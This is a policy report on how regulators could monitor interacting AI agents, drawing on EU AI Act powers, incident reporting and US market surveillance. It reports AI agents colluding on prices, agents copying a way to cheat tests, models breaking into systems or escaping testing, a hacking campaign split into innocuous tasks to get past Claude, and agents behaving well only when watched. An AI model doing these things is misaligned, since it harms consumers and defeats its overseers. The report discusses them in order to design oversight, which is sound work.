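Agents can move between industries more easily than regulators can. Suppose a cold forecast pushes up electricity prices. Energy companies' agents sell bonds to raise cash, investment funds' agents notice the falling bonds and sell too, and banks' agents respond by lending less to energy companies, which then have to sell more bonds. Each part of this loop looks normal to the regulator that watches it, because the energy regulator is used to high prices in cold weather, the securities regulator to firms selling when they need cash, and the bank supervisor to cautious lending.

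The law could name a lead regulator, perhaps the one responsible for the market where the first serious losses appear, and let it demand records from the others. Regulators can also build joint teams before anything goes wrong. The European Central Bank supervises each of the euro area's largest banks with a team that includes staff from national authorities. The SEC and the CFTC also worked together on the crash of 2010, but they had to assemble much of the evidence afterwards. A joint team watching AI agents would need permission to combine records routinely.

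Incident reports could help a lead regulator notice that several cases are connected, but only if the forms allow for incidents involving more than one system. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticized the EU's draft guidance on serious AI incidents for assuming that a single system causes each incident. In the bond example, regulators might receive three separate reports, or none, since no individual system failed. They also called for ways for researchers, users and whistleblowers to report problems. Outsiders might be the first to notice a loop that crosses several industries.

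Regulators' skills and budgets also vary. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now share a set of questions, documents and risk tiers. This should help a small agency ask a bank sensible questions, but the agency would still need someone who knows how to rerun an agent's decision. Several regulators could share a technical team for that.

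Sector regulators also need political support, because an examiner who finds a problem must be able to press the bank to fix it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. If a sector regulator were assigned to monitor interactions among AI agents, such policies would apply to that work too.

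Firms have reason to fear duplicate reports. If banking, consumer and competition authorities each wanted records of 10 million agent payments in their own formats, firms would have to file 30 million records. Under a shared standard, firms could file each record once and let each authority use the fields it needs. EU energy rules already spare firms from reporting an energy derivative to the energy regulator if they have reported it under financial rules. Breeden warns that AI firms and payment systems are all developing their own protocols for agents, so standards would be easier to agree on now than later.

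Sector regulators may also need records from AI providers, which usually fall outside the industries they oversee. Finance has made some progress on this. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has hired more cybersecurity specialists since gaining the power to supervise key IT suppliers to EU banks. Britain has a similar regime for suppliers that the financial system depends on. But Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee criticized the finance ministry in April for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. Even a strong version of these rules would cover a provider's services to banks but not to retailers.

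Some places where agents interact have no sector regulator. Competition and consumer authorities cover most ordinary commerce, but a public code repository or a social network for agents may involve no sale and no obvious consumer. If agents from different firms copied a way of cheating tests from a shared repository, the first regulator to notice might be the one responsible for whatever the faulty code later broke. Joint teams and shared standards don't solve this, because no regulator would have a duty to start looking. A legislature could assign such places to an existing authority by default, but that authority would lack the industry knowledge that makes sector regulators attractive.

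### What a competition authority would have seen

Suppose the twelve retailers sell only through their own websites. A competition authority with no price feed might first hear about the 18% increase from a shopper or a journalist. It could then order the retailers to produce their records, though some might already have deleted the earliest entries.

With a feed like Germany's, the authority would have every price change from the beginning:

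| | Without a price feed | With a price feed |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | A complaint, probably after the kettle reaches $47.20 | An automatic alert after a week, at about $42.27 |
| Price history | Whatever the retailers kept | Every change at all twelve retailers |
| Who follows whom | Unknown until the authority has joined the logs | Visible from the order of changes, if the clocks agree |
| Wholesale costs | Unknown until the retailers answer | The same |
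| Models and instructions behind the agents | Unknown until the retailers and providers answer | The same |

The feed would need the exact time of each price change as well as a deadline for reporting it. The authority would also need a way to deal with false alarms. If it tracked 2,000 products and ordinary cost increases raised the prices of 1% of them by more than 5% in a given week, it would get 20 false alerts. It could first check whether one retailer's increases regularly came before the others', then ask for wholesale invoices in the few cases that still looked odd.

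Suppose the invoices showed that the wholesale price of the kettle had risen from $25 to $26. Higher costs would explain about $1 of the $7.20 increase. The authority could ask X and Y to rerun the agents' decisions with different rival prices, and might find that most of the agents raised their prices because the others had. In the United States, the authority would still have no agreement to prosecute. In Britain or Germany, it could investigate the market and might eventually limit how often the retailers could raise their prices.

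Whether the feed is worth having depends on the market. If the retailers sold 5,000 of these kettles a week, a price of $47.20 would cost shoppers an extra $36,000 a week. A feed costing $120,000 a year would pay for itself if it ended one such increase a little over three weeks sooner, even before counting the retailers' other products. Most markets will not have a problem like this in a given year, so permanent feeds probably make sense only for a few large markets such as fuel. For kettles, the authority could have the power to switch on a temporary feed when prices look unusual, although it would then miss how the increase began.

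## A central AI office as the watcher

A central AI office could cover places that have no sector regulator, such as public code repositories and social networks for agents. It could also compare industries and demand information from AI providers. The European Commission's AI Office already has stronger powers than its American and British counterparts. But the EU designed those powers to enforce the AI Act, and they don't give the office general authority to collect records of how different firms' agents interact.

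### What a central office could add

Suppose provider X updates its model on March 3, and agents that run on it start matching rivals' price increases more often. The table gives the share of rivals' increases that agents match within a minute, in the month before the update and the month after:

| Market | X's agents, before | X's agents, after | Y's agents, before | Y's agents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
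| Kettles | 20% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Hotel rooms | 30% | 52% | 29% | 30% |
| Electricity plans | 12% | 33% | 13% | 12% |

A competition authority looking only at kettles might blame wholesale costs, and an energy regulator might blame the price of gas. An office with all the figures would see that the change began at the same time in three unrelated markets and affected only X's agents, and would infer that the update was the likely cause. X could see the change among its own customers but wouldn't have Y's figures for comparison.

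A central office could also test rival providers' models together. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an experiment that combined two models that are now old, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately. Neither provider would have found this by testing only its own model.

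A common record format would help authorities follow agents from one industry to another. If an energy regulator identifies companies by license number and a bank supervisor uses bank codes, someone has to match the two lists before tracing a chain of bond sales between companies on them. Nugteren, a fellow at the Mila research institute who also works at Microsoft AI, wants European standards bodies to develop agent identifiers and rules for logging across providers.

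### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and restrict access to them. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

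These powers could help the office watch interacting agents, at least indirectly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion among the tendencies providers should evaluate, so the office could ask X what its tests showed. But Nugteren points out that such tests examine only one model at a time.

The office has newer powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the office sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on two groups of systems:

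- Systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. There are exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, courts, policing and some financial services.
- Systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, as designated under EU law.

The office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. National authorities supervise the others. For the twelve retailers, the answer would depend on who built each pricing agent:

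| Who built Retailer A's agent | What the AI Office supervises | What national authorities supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Provider X, on its own model | The model and X's agent product | Retailer A's use of the agent |
| A separate software company, on X's model | The model | The software company and Retailer A |
| A very large marketplace, as part of its site | The marketplace's agent product | Retailer A's use of the agent |

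Within its remit, the office can ask a company for information through a simple request or a formal decision. The company must answer a formal decision. It may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The office can also inspect premises, copy records, order a company to give it access to an AI system, and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. It can order a company to keep data, which might stop X from deleting the requests that an investigator would later want to rerun.

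However, the office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which imposes few duties on an ordinary pricing agent. Under the amended Act, the office may use the information it collects this way "only for the purpose of this Regulation." If it found signs of price-fixing in X's records, it apparently couldn't give them to a competition authority for a cartel case.

The July amendment delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

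### How the office has used its powers

The office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave the office an incident to ask about. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to both the office and the public. But Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

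Other companies have had similar incidents. Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. These doubts probably arise because many of the Act's duties apply only after a company puts a model on the market.

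In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A body that monitored agents itself would already have some answers to the first two questions. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers ask the EU to develop the capacity to verify what providers tell it. Without that capacity, an office that monitored interactions by questioning providers could not verify their answers either.

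### Who receives reports of serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually to a national authority. A separate article covers the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement that their providers report "without undue delay" to the AI Office. The July amendment added another route:

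| What was involved | Who receives the report |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| A high-risk system that the AI Office supervises | The AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority |
| Any other high-risk system | A national authority |

Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents. The amendment left the article's start date at August 2, 2026, but the article applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems don't start until December 2027, so the article probably has little practical effect yet. National authorities may not be ready either. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission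 about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for Article 73 reports in September 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticize the draft for assuming that one system is at fault and that the harm comes from a single event. They want the guidance to account for many small events adding up to one serious incident. For example, when a state-linked group split a hacking campaign into innocuous tasks for Anthropic's Claude, no single task would clearly have counted as an incident.

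Nugteren describes how the current rules could also divide the evidence. If a model's tendencies and how a company used it both contributed to an incident, one report might go to the AI Office and another to a national authority. If several providers' systems were involved, each provider would report only what was in its own logs. Suppose a hospital's ordering agent and a supplier's agent interpret "deadline" differently, and medicine arrives a day late. Both providers might find that their agents worked correctly and report nothing.

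Even with complete logs, it may not be possible to tell who was at fault. Nugteren cites a study in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the step where it went wrong only 14.2% of the time. Human experts spent more than 30 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them. An authority should therefore not expect a provider to identify the cause in its first report, particularly when the other agent belongs to someone else.

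The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked agents as a single system when they together serve a high-risk purpose, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into five agents. Nugteren welcomes this but notes that it doesn't cover separately controlled agents that cause harm together without sharing such a purpose.

Some problems with incident reporting would remain even if the guidance covered interactions. Sidhu and colleagues list several open questions:

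- **Near misses:** The AI Act's definition mostly requires actual harm. If the hospital's staff noticed the wrong deadline in time, no one would have to report it, although the same error could recur elsewhere.
- **Counting:** If agents overcharge 10,000 people by €3 each, an authority could treat this as one incident, 10,000 incidents or none.
- **Level of detail:** A report could aim to explain the cause or only to help an authority decide whether to investigate. The Commission's template asks mainly for the product and its version. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has a template that also asks whether several interacting systems were involved.

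A shared incident number would be useful, and the first company to report could send it to the others involved. Two reports about the same late medicine would then carry the same number, even if one went to Brussels and the other to Madrid.

### The United States and Britain

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. But the framework covers testing models before release, not collecting records of what customers' agents do afterwards.

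In September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor might check whether the company that hired it monitors its customers' agents. But it would have no obvious right to see a retailer's logs, and two companies' auditors might not be able to compare their findings.

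Some US states do require reports. In California, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition of a critical safety incident includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody has been hurt. New York has adopted the same definition. This definition covers dangerous behavior by a model better than the EU's does, but it would not cover twelve pricing agents behaving normally.

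Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The government set it up without statutory powers, so it depends on AI companies for access to their models. It could probably run good experiments on interacting agents, but it couldn't make a marketplace hand over its records.

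| Body | Access to models | Power to demand data on deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Compulsory | Only for systems in its remit, and only to enforce the AI Act |
| US federal framework | Voluntary on paper, before release | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | By agreement with each company | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | None |

In all three places, companies still have a lot of discretion. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies decide how, when and what to report after their AI gets out of control, and that governments want this to change.

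### The Office of Financial Research

The United States has already tried a central data office in finance. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators couldn't quickly work out which firms would lose money. Two years later, Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) within the Treasury to collect and standardize data from across the financial system. The OFR supports a council of the main financial regulators. It can warn them about a risk but can't order a bank to act on it.

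One of the OFR's successes was helping to lead the international effort to create the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company across all markets and countries. A register of AI agents could use these codes to show which company is accountable for each agent.

The OFR also publishes data on hedge funds and money market funds, much of which the SEC had already collected. Getting new data from companies took much longer. Congress let the OFR subpoena financial companies, but only after it had coordinated with their regulators and determined in writing that it needed the data. The OFR doesn't appear to have ever issued a subpoena.

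Instead, the OFR wrote two rules requiring regular reports on repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. A sudden loss of repo funding had helped bring down Lehman. The first, in 2019, covered repos that pass through a clearing house, and the second, in 2024, covered repos that firms arrange directly with each other. The largest dealers began reporting those direct repos in December 2024, 14 years after Congress created the office.

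A voluntary trial in 2022 had already shown why this data was useful. Nine dealers gave the OFR their records for three days in June. In more than 70% of the direct repos backed by US Treasury securities, the lender had not asked for collateral worth more than the loan. Regulators had little idea how common this was across the market, though each dealer knew its own terms.

Fees on large financial companies fund the Office of Financial Research (OFR), so it doesn't depend on annual appropriations. This didn't protect it from cuts, because it is part of the Treasury. Its budget was about $100 million in 2017, but the first Trump administration then cut that by roughly a quarter and planned to eliminate more than a third of the office's jobs. The budget grew again under President Biden.

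The OFR's experience suggests that giving a central office the power to collect data is not enough. A law could set a date for the office to start collecting data and name the first markets it must cover. It could also require the relevant regulator to respond to each warning within a month and say what it will do. Otherwise, a problem could continue even after the office correctly identified it, because the office would have no power to act.

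### Objections to a central office

A central office would know less than a sector regulator about how a market works. In 2013, fund managers and some SEC officials said that an Office of Financial Research report on asset management misunderstood the industry. An AI office could similarly mistake normal month-end bond sales for herding. It could borrow staff from sector regulators, as the amended AI Act lets the EU office borrow experts from national authorities. It could also leave interpretation to the sector regulators and concentrate on patterns that cross industries.

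The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the earlier example, a competition authority tracking 2,000 products got 20 false alerts a week. At the same rate, an office tracking 200,000 products across the economy would get 2,000. If all 36 people worked on nothing else, each would have to clear about 11 per working day. Under the July amendment, the office is to receive adequate resources, but the normal EU budget process will determine the amount.

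A government that dislikes a central office's findings can cut its budget or replace its leaders, and then every industry loses its monitor at once. It could also use the office to punish a particular AI company. Fixed terms for the office's leaders and a duty to publish its decisions would help. Letting sector regulators keep their own powers and records would also help, because they could continue monitoring if the central office stopped working.

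A single database of every firm's agent activity would contain prices, suppliers, payments and negotiating limits that spies, criminals and competitors would want. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its central personnel office.

An office could avoid much of this risk, and some of the work, by receiving alerts instead of full records:

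1. The office sets a common record format and tells companies and regulators which patterns to look for.
2. Marketplaces, providers and sector regulators keep their own records and search them.
3. When one of them finds a pattern, it sends the office a short alert with the market, the dates, the agent identifiers and the model versions.
4. The office compares alerts from different sources. It asks for the underlying records only if several alerts seem connected or one looks serious.

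If each of the twelve retailers' agents changed the kettle's price 40 times a day, they would produce 10,080 records in three weeks. The marketplace could summarize the pattern in one page. Someone who broke into the office would learn that it was looking at kettles, but would not get every retailer's costs and pricing instructions.

Alerts can still overwhelm an office. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity with the Treasury in fiscal 2023, partly because they can be penalized for failing to report but rarely for reporting too much. A company might also withhold alerts about activity it profits from, such as rising prices that increase a marketplace's commission. The office would need the power to check a random sample of the original records and to update the list of patterns when researchers discover new ones.

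The alert system seems better than one giant database, at least at first. Its main weakness is that it depends on someone else holding useful records, so it would work well for marketplaces and banks but poorly for agents that meet on the open internet.

### What a central office would have learned about the retailers

Suppose the twelve retailers share one marketplace. The EU AI Office, with its current powers, would probably learn very little while the price was rising. An office that received alerts could act much sooner:

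| Time | Price of the kettle | EU AI Office today | Office that receives alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 1 | $42.27 | Nothing | The marketplace reports that the sellers' agents are following one another |
| End of week 2 | $44.67 | Nothing | X and Y identify the model behind each agent, and the office compares the case with alerts from other markets |
| End of week 3 | $47.20 | Perhaps a complaint or a news story | A competition authority has the alerts and is checking wholesale costs |

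The current EU office could ask X and Y whether their tests had found a tendency to collude. It might get a useful answer, but nothing would prompt it to ask in the first week. The price rise does not appear to count as a serious incident, and the retailers would be outside the office's remit. If X had also built the agents it supplied, the office could investigate X's product, but only if it suspected a breach of the AI Act.

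The office that received alerts might discover in the second week that X's agents had also begun to follow rivals more closely in the hotel and electricity markets. It could then ask X what had changed on March 3. The marketplace, or a competition authority studying kettles, would not have known to ask that. If X reversed the update, prices might stop rising before anyone had proved a violation. If only the kettle market were affected, the office would have little to add and should pass the case to the competition authority.

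If the retailers sold only through their own websites, no marketplace could send the first alert. The office would have to wait for a competition authority with a price feed to notice the pattern, or for X to notice it among its seven customers. If neither did, the office would probably learn about the increase from a shopper's complaint.

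## How shared records become cases and penalties

An authority could hold every record from the twelve retailers and still not learn why kettles cost more. Someone has to search the records, choose which patterns to investigate and prove that a particular firm broke a rule. In US stock markets, the self-regulatory organizations jointly own the database, but one of them, FINRA, does much of the searching.

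### How exchanges hand surveillance to FINRA

Every US exchange must police its own members. The SEC's *Staff Paper on Cross-Market Regulatory Coordination* (2020) explains that exchanges watch their own trading in real time and understand the peculiarities of their own markets, such as opening auctions. But brokers often belong to several exchanges and spread their trading among them, so several exchanges may review the same activity. Exchanges can give this work to FINRA in two ways:

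| | Contract | Allocation plan (Rule 17d-2) |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The exchange and FINRA negotiate the work and a fee | The organizations propose a plan, and the SEC approves it after public comment |
| Who remains responsible | The exchange, which must oversee FINRA's work | FINRA |
| Which firms it covers | Whichever the two agree on | Firms that belong to both organizations |
| Whether the public can read it | Usually not | Yes |

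Under one plan for insider trading, FINRA handles surveillance, investigation and enforcement for its own members, whichever exchange the trade took place on, according to the SEC. The latest version of the plan, in the SEC's *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2* (2026), includes FINRA and 20 exchanges.

By late 2020, FINRA's cross-market program covered all US stock trading but only about 45% of options volume. Options exchanges also divide some of the work by assigning each member they share to one exchange.

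The Intermarket Surveillance Group (ISG), which dates from 1981, lets exchanges and regulators in several countries request information from one another. It does not transfer duties between them, as an allocation plan does. With the CAT due to give every US exchange the same cross-market data, the exchanges and FINRA formed a working group within the ISG to reduce duplicate investigations. FINRA reminded firms of the group in its *Information Notice* (2024).

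Online marketplaces would face a similar choice between hiring a surveillance company by contract and using one under an approved plan. A marketplace that hired by contract would stay responsible for whatever the company missed, but it could choose a company that rarely finds anything. An authority could vet the company first under an approved plan, which seems safer where rising prices increase the marketplace's commission. The law should also say who keeps the fines, because an organization that kept them might favor easy cases. SEC staff listed this as an open question about giving cross-market work to a single organization.

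### A manipulation that crosses exchanges

Eric Oscher had worked as a specialist on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) before co-founding the trading firm Briargate. The SEC (2015) found that he and the firm ran a spoofing scheme from October 2011 to September 2012. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader plans to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. The scheme relied on some exchanges opening before the NYSE does at 9:30 a.m.:

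1. Oscher placed large orders on the NYSE before it opened, for example to buy a stock.
2. Other traders saw the apparent demand, and the price often rose.
3. He sold the stock at the higher price on an exchange that was already open.
4. He canceled the NYSE orders before 9:30, so they never led to a trade.
5. He closed out his position on the other exchanges.

Suppose the price rose from $20.00 to $20.10, and Oscher sold 10,000 shares at $20.10 and bought them back at $20.00, making $1,000. The NYSE's records would show a canceled order, which is common, and the other exchange's would show someone selling at a good price. To see the manipulation, an investigator would have to arrange both sets of records in a single timeline and know that the same trader placed the orders on both exchanges.

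The real scheme made about $525,000. In October 2015, Briargate and Oscher agreed to give up the profits with interest and pay penalties of $350,000 and $150,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. Regulators caught this cross-market manipulation without the CAT, which was not yet running, but the case came three years after the scheme ended.

Retailer A could do something similar with its pricing agent. It could raise the kettle's price on its own website, where it sells very few, and wait for rivals' agents to copy the increase on the marketplace. It could then undercut them there while still charging more than before. The marketplace's records would make A look like the cheapest seller.

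### What cross-market records have caught

FINRA said in Behavox's undated interview, *FINRA on Algo Compliance, CAT, and the Future of Supervision and Surveillance*, that about 90% of its recent cross-market alerts involved more than one exchange and about 70% involved more than one broker. The alerts are not proven violations, and a program that looks for cross-market activity will find a lot of it, but most of the alerts concerned activity that no single exchange or broker could have seen in full.

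Searching on this scale takes a lot of preparation. In 2018, FINRA received data from 17 exchanges, more than 60 other trading venues and almost 1,400 brokers. It combined this data, which came in different formats, into one view of each market, then ran almost 200 detection patterns covering more than 300 possible threats.

The SEC says regulators use the CAT's records of routed, changed and canceled orders to investigate spoofing and layering, a related tactic that uses several false orders at different prices. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that opposes cutting back the CAT, lists three cases in which the SEC credited the database:

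| Announced | Alleged conduct | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | An asset manager's employee tipped off a trader before the firm placed large orders | At least $47 million |
| December 2024 | A trader spoofed thinly traded stocks, sometimes using accounts at several brokers or in other people's names | Over $380,000 |
| August 2025 | Two employees of a company that helps clients with public filings traded on the clients' secrets | Over $2 million |

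Better Markets says the SEC could not have uncovered such misconduct without the CAT. This claim is most convincing for the spoofing case, because "blue sheets" leave out canceled orders. The other two schemes involved completed trades, so the CAT may mainly have made those investigations faster.

Better Markets also points out that the CAT's new three-year limit on stored data is shorter than the five years the government generally has to bring a securities fraud case. When the SEC charged Briargate, all the false orders were more than three years old. The law should require records of agents' interactions to be kept at least until the deadline for bringing a case has passed.

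### Knight Capital: liability without intent

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of US stock trading. In late July 2012 it installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

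On August 1, a signal meant for the new software started the old program. The old program was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. But Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the program, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

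The errors also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10%, and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders.

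The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit the risks of their trading, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to disrupt the market. Brokers must also describe the controls in writing, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight fell short on all three requirements. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty on October 16, 2013, in its first case under the rule, and required Knight to hire an independent consultant. Knight did not admit or deny the findings.

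The SEC has also applied the rule to firms with less dramatic failures. Its *Latour Trading Charged With Market Structure Rule Violations* (2015) describes a settlement of more than $8 million with a high-frequency trading firm that broke this rule and another over nearly four years.

### Navinder Sarao: five years from crash to charges

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 stock index from Britain, using an automated program to place orders he intended to cancel. The CFTC (2016) said he manipulated the market on at least 12 days, including May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash. How much he contributed to the crash is uncertain, and regulators did not identify him in their joint report in September 2010.

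US prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against Navinder Sarao on February 11, 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The CFTC (2015) filed its own case under seal on April 17 and made it public when British authorities arrested him. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. A court ordered him to pay a penalty of about $25.7 million and give up about $12.9 million in profits, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats.

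| | Knight Capital | Navinder Sarao |
|---|---|---|
| Event | August 1, 2012 | Crash of May 6, 2010 |
| First charges | October 2013, after 14 months | February 2015, after 57 months |
| What the authority had to show | Inadequate controls | Deliberate deception |
| Payment ordered | $12 million | About $38.6 million |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of not having to prove intent, because everyone knew on August 1 which firm had failed, whereas Sarao was harder to find. But he traded one contract on one exchange, which had all his orders, so missing cross-market data probably doesn't explain much of the delay. Today's CAT would not have helped, because it does not cover futures.

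The law firm Hagens Berman says a whistleblower it represented prompted both cases. The firm has a reason to advertise this, but if it is right, the evidence sat in the exchange's records until someone told the authorities where to look. Meanwhile, by the CFTC's account, Sarao kept trying to manipulate the market until April 2015.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an authority monitors 10 million agent interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

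- Real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, the authority needs more than 200 people working eight hours a day to check them all. Catching every harmful interaction would barely change this, while reducing false alarms would help much more:

| Harmful interactions caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alerts per day | Share that are real |
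|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | About 10,010 | 1 in 1,011 |
| 100% | 0.1% | About 10,010 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 90% | 0.01% | About 1,009 | 1 in 112 |

Linking records is another way to reduce the work. Suppose the 10 million interactions come from a million pairs of agents, each interacting 10 times a day, and 10 of those pairs do something harmful once a day. The authority investigates any pair with at least three alerts in a week, instead of checking every alert.

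An innocent pair has 70 interactions a week, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alert. The chance of three or more false alerts in a week is about 0.005%, so around 50 of the million innocent pairs would qualify. Practically all 10 harmful pairs would also qualify, since each would normally produce about seven alerts. The authority would have about 60 pairs to investigate, and one in six would be harmful. Without the links, it would have about 70,000 separate alerts that week.

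In practice the results would be worse, because false alarms aren't random. Two agents with an unusual but legal contract might set off the detector every day. An analyst could clear that pair once and record why. Waiting a week also gives harm time to spread, so a very large payment or a sudden burst of activity should go straight to an analyst.

Grouping by pair would miss a bank run, in which thousands of agents might each act only once. To detect one, the authority would need to group alerts by bank, time and model version. FINRA already uses context in a small way. Its monthly *ATS Cross Manipulation Summary Report* to firms separates cases with a "relationship", presumably between the parties to a trade, from those without one.

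An authority also needs to decide what each level of evidence justifies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes closer scrutiny after a weak signal, an audit or restricted communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high. It also recommends some random audits, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect a check.

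### Whom to charge when no firm intended the result

Suppose the authority proves that the retailers' agents raised kettle prices by following one another, but no retailer wanted them to. Investigators can trace a human cartel to the people who ran it, but Idowu and colleagues say it is extraordinarily difficult to tell which parts of a model or its training produced collusion. They also say that punishing a deployer for behavior it did not program could be unfair.

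The Knight case suggests charging each firm for failing to do something within its control:

| Firm | Possible duty | What the authority would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Test whether its agent follows rivals' increases more readily than their cuts, and have an executive certify the result | It skipped the test or ignored the result |
| Provider X | Warn deployers if an update makes agents follow rivals more closely | It knew and did not warn them |
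| Marketplace | Search for agents that follow one another, and report what it finds | It did not search or report |

This avoids arguments about what an AI model intended, but it could also encourage firms to treat compliance as paperwork. The SEC found that in its reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering enough what could go wrong. The retailers' tests should therefore include situations the retailers did not choose, such as a rival suddenly doubling its price.

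Prices could also rise together even if all twelve retailers met their duties, which would make a fine hard to justify. The authority could instead tell each retailer what its agent was doing and give it two weeks to fix the problem. A retailer that did nothing would be breaking the law from then on, whatever it had intended at first.

Penalties would also have to work differently from Knight's. The $12 million fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost in the accident. The retailers profited from the price rise, so an authority would have to take away that gain before a fine could deter anyone.

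### Penalties for missing and false records

A firm has a reason to delete a log if the penalty for losing it is smaller than the penalty for what it shows. Suppose Retailer A ignored a warning and made an extra $3,600 a week for ten weeks, or $36,000. If the authority has a one-in-four chance of catching A after it deletes the evidence, the fine would have to exceed $144,000 to make deletion unprofitable on average. If other firms' matching records raise the chance to nine in ten, a fine of just over $40,000 is enough, so linking records lets the authority deter cheating with smaller fines.

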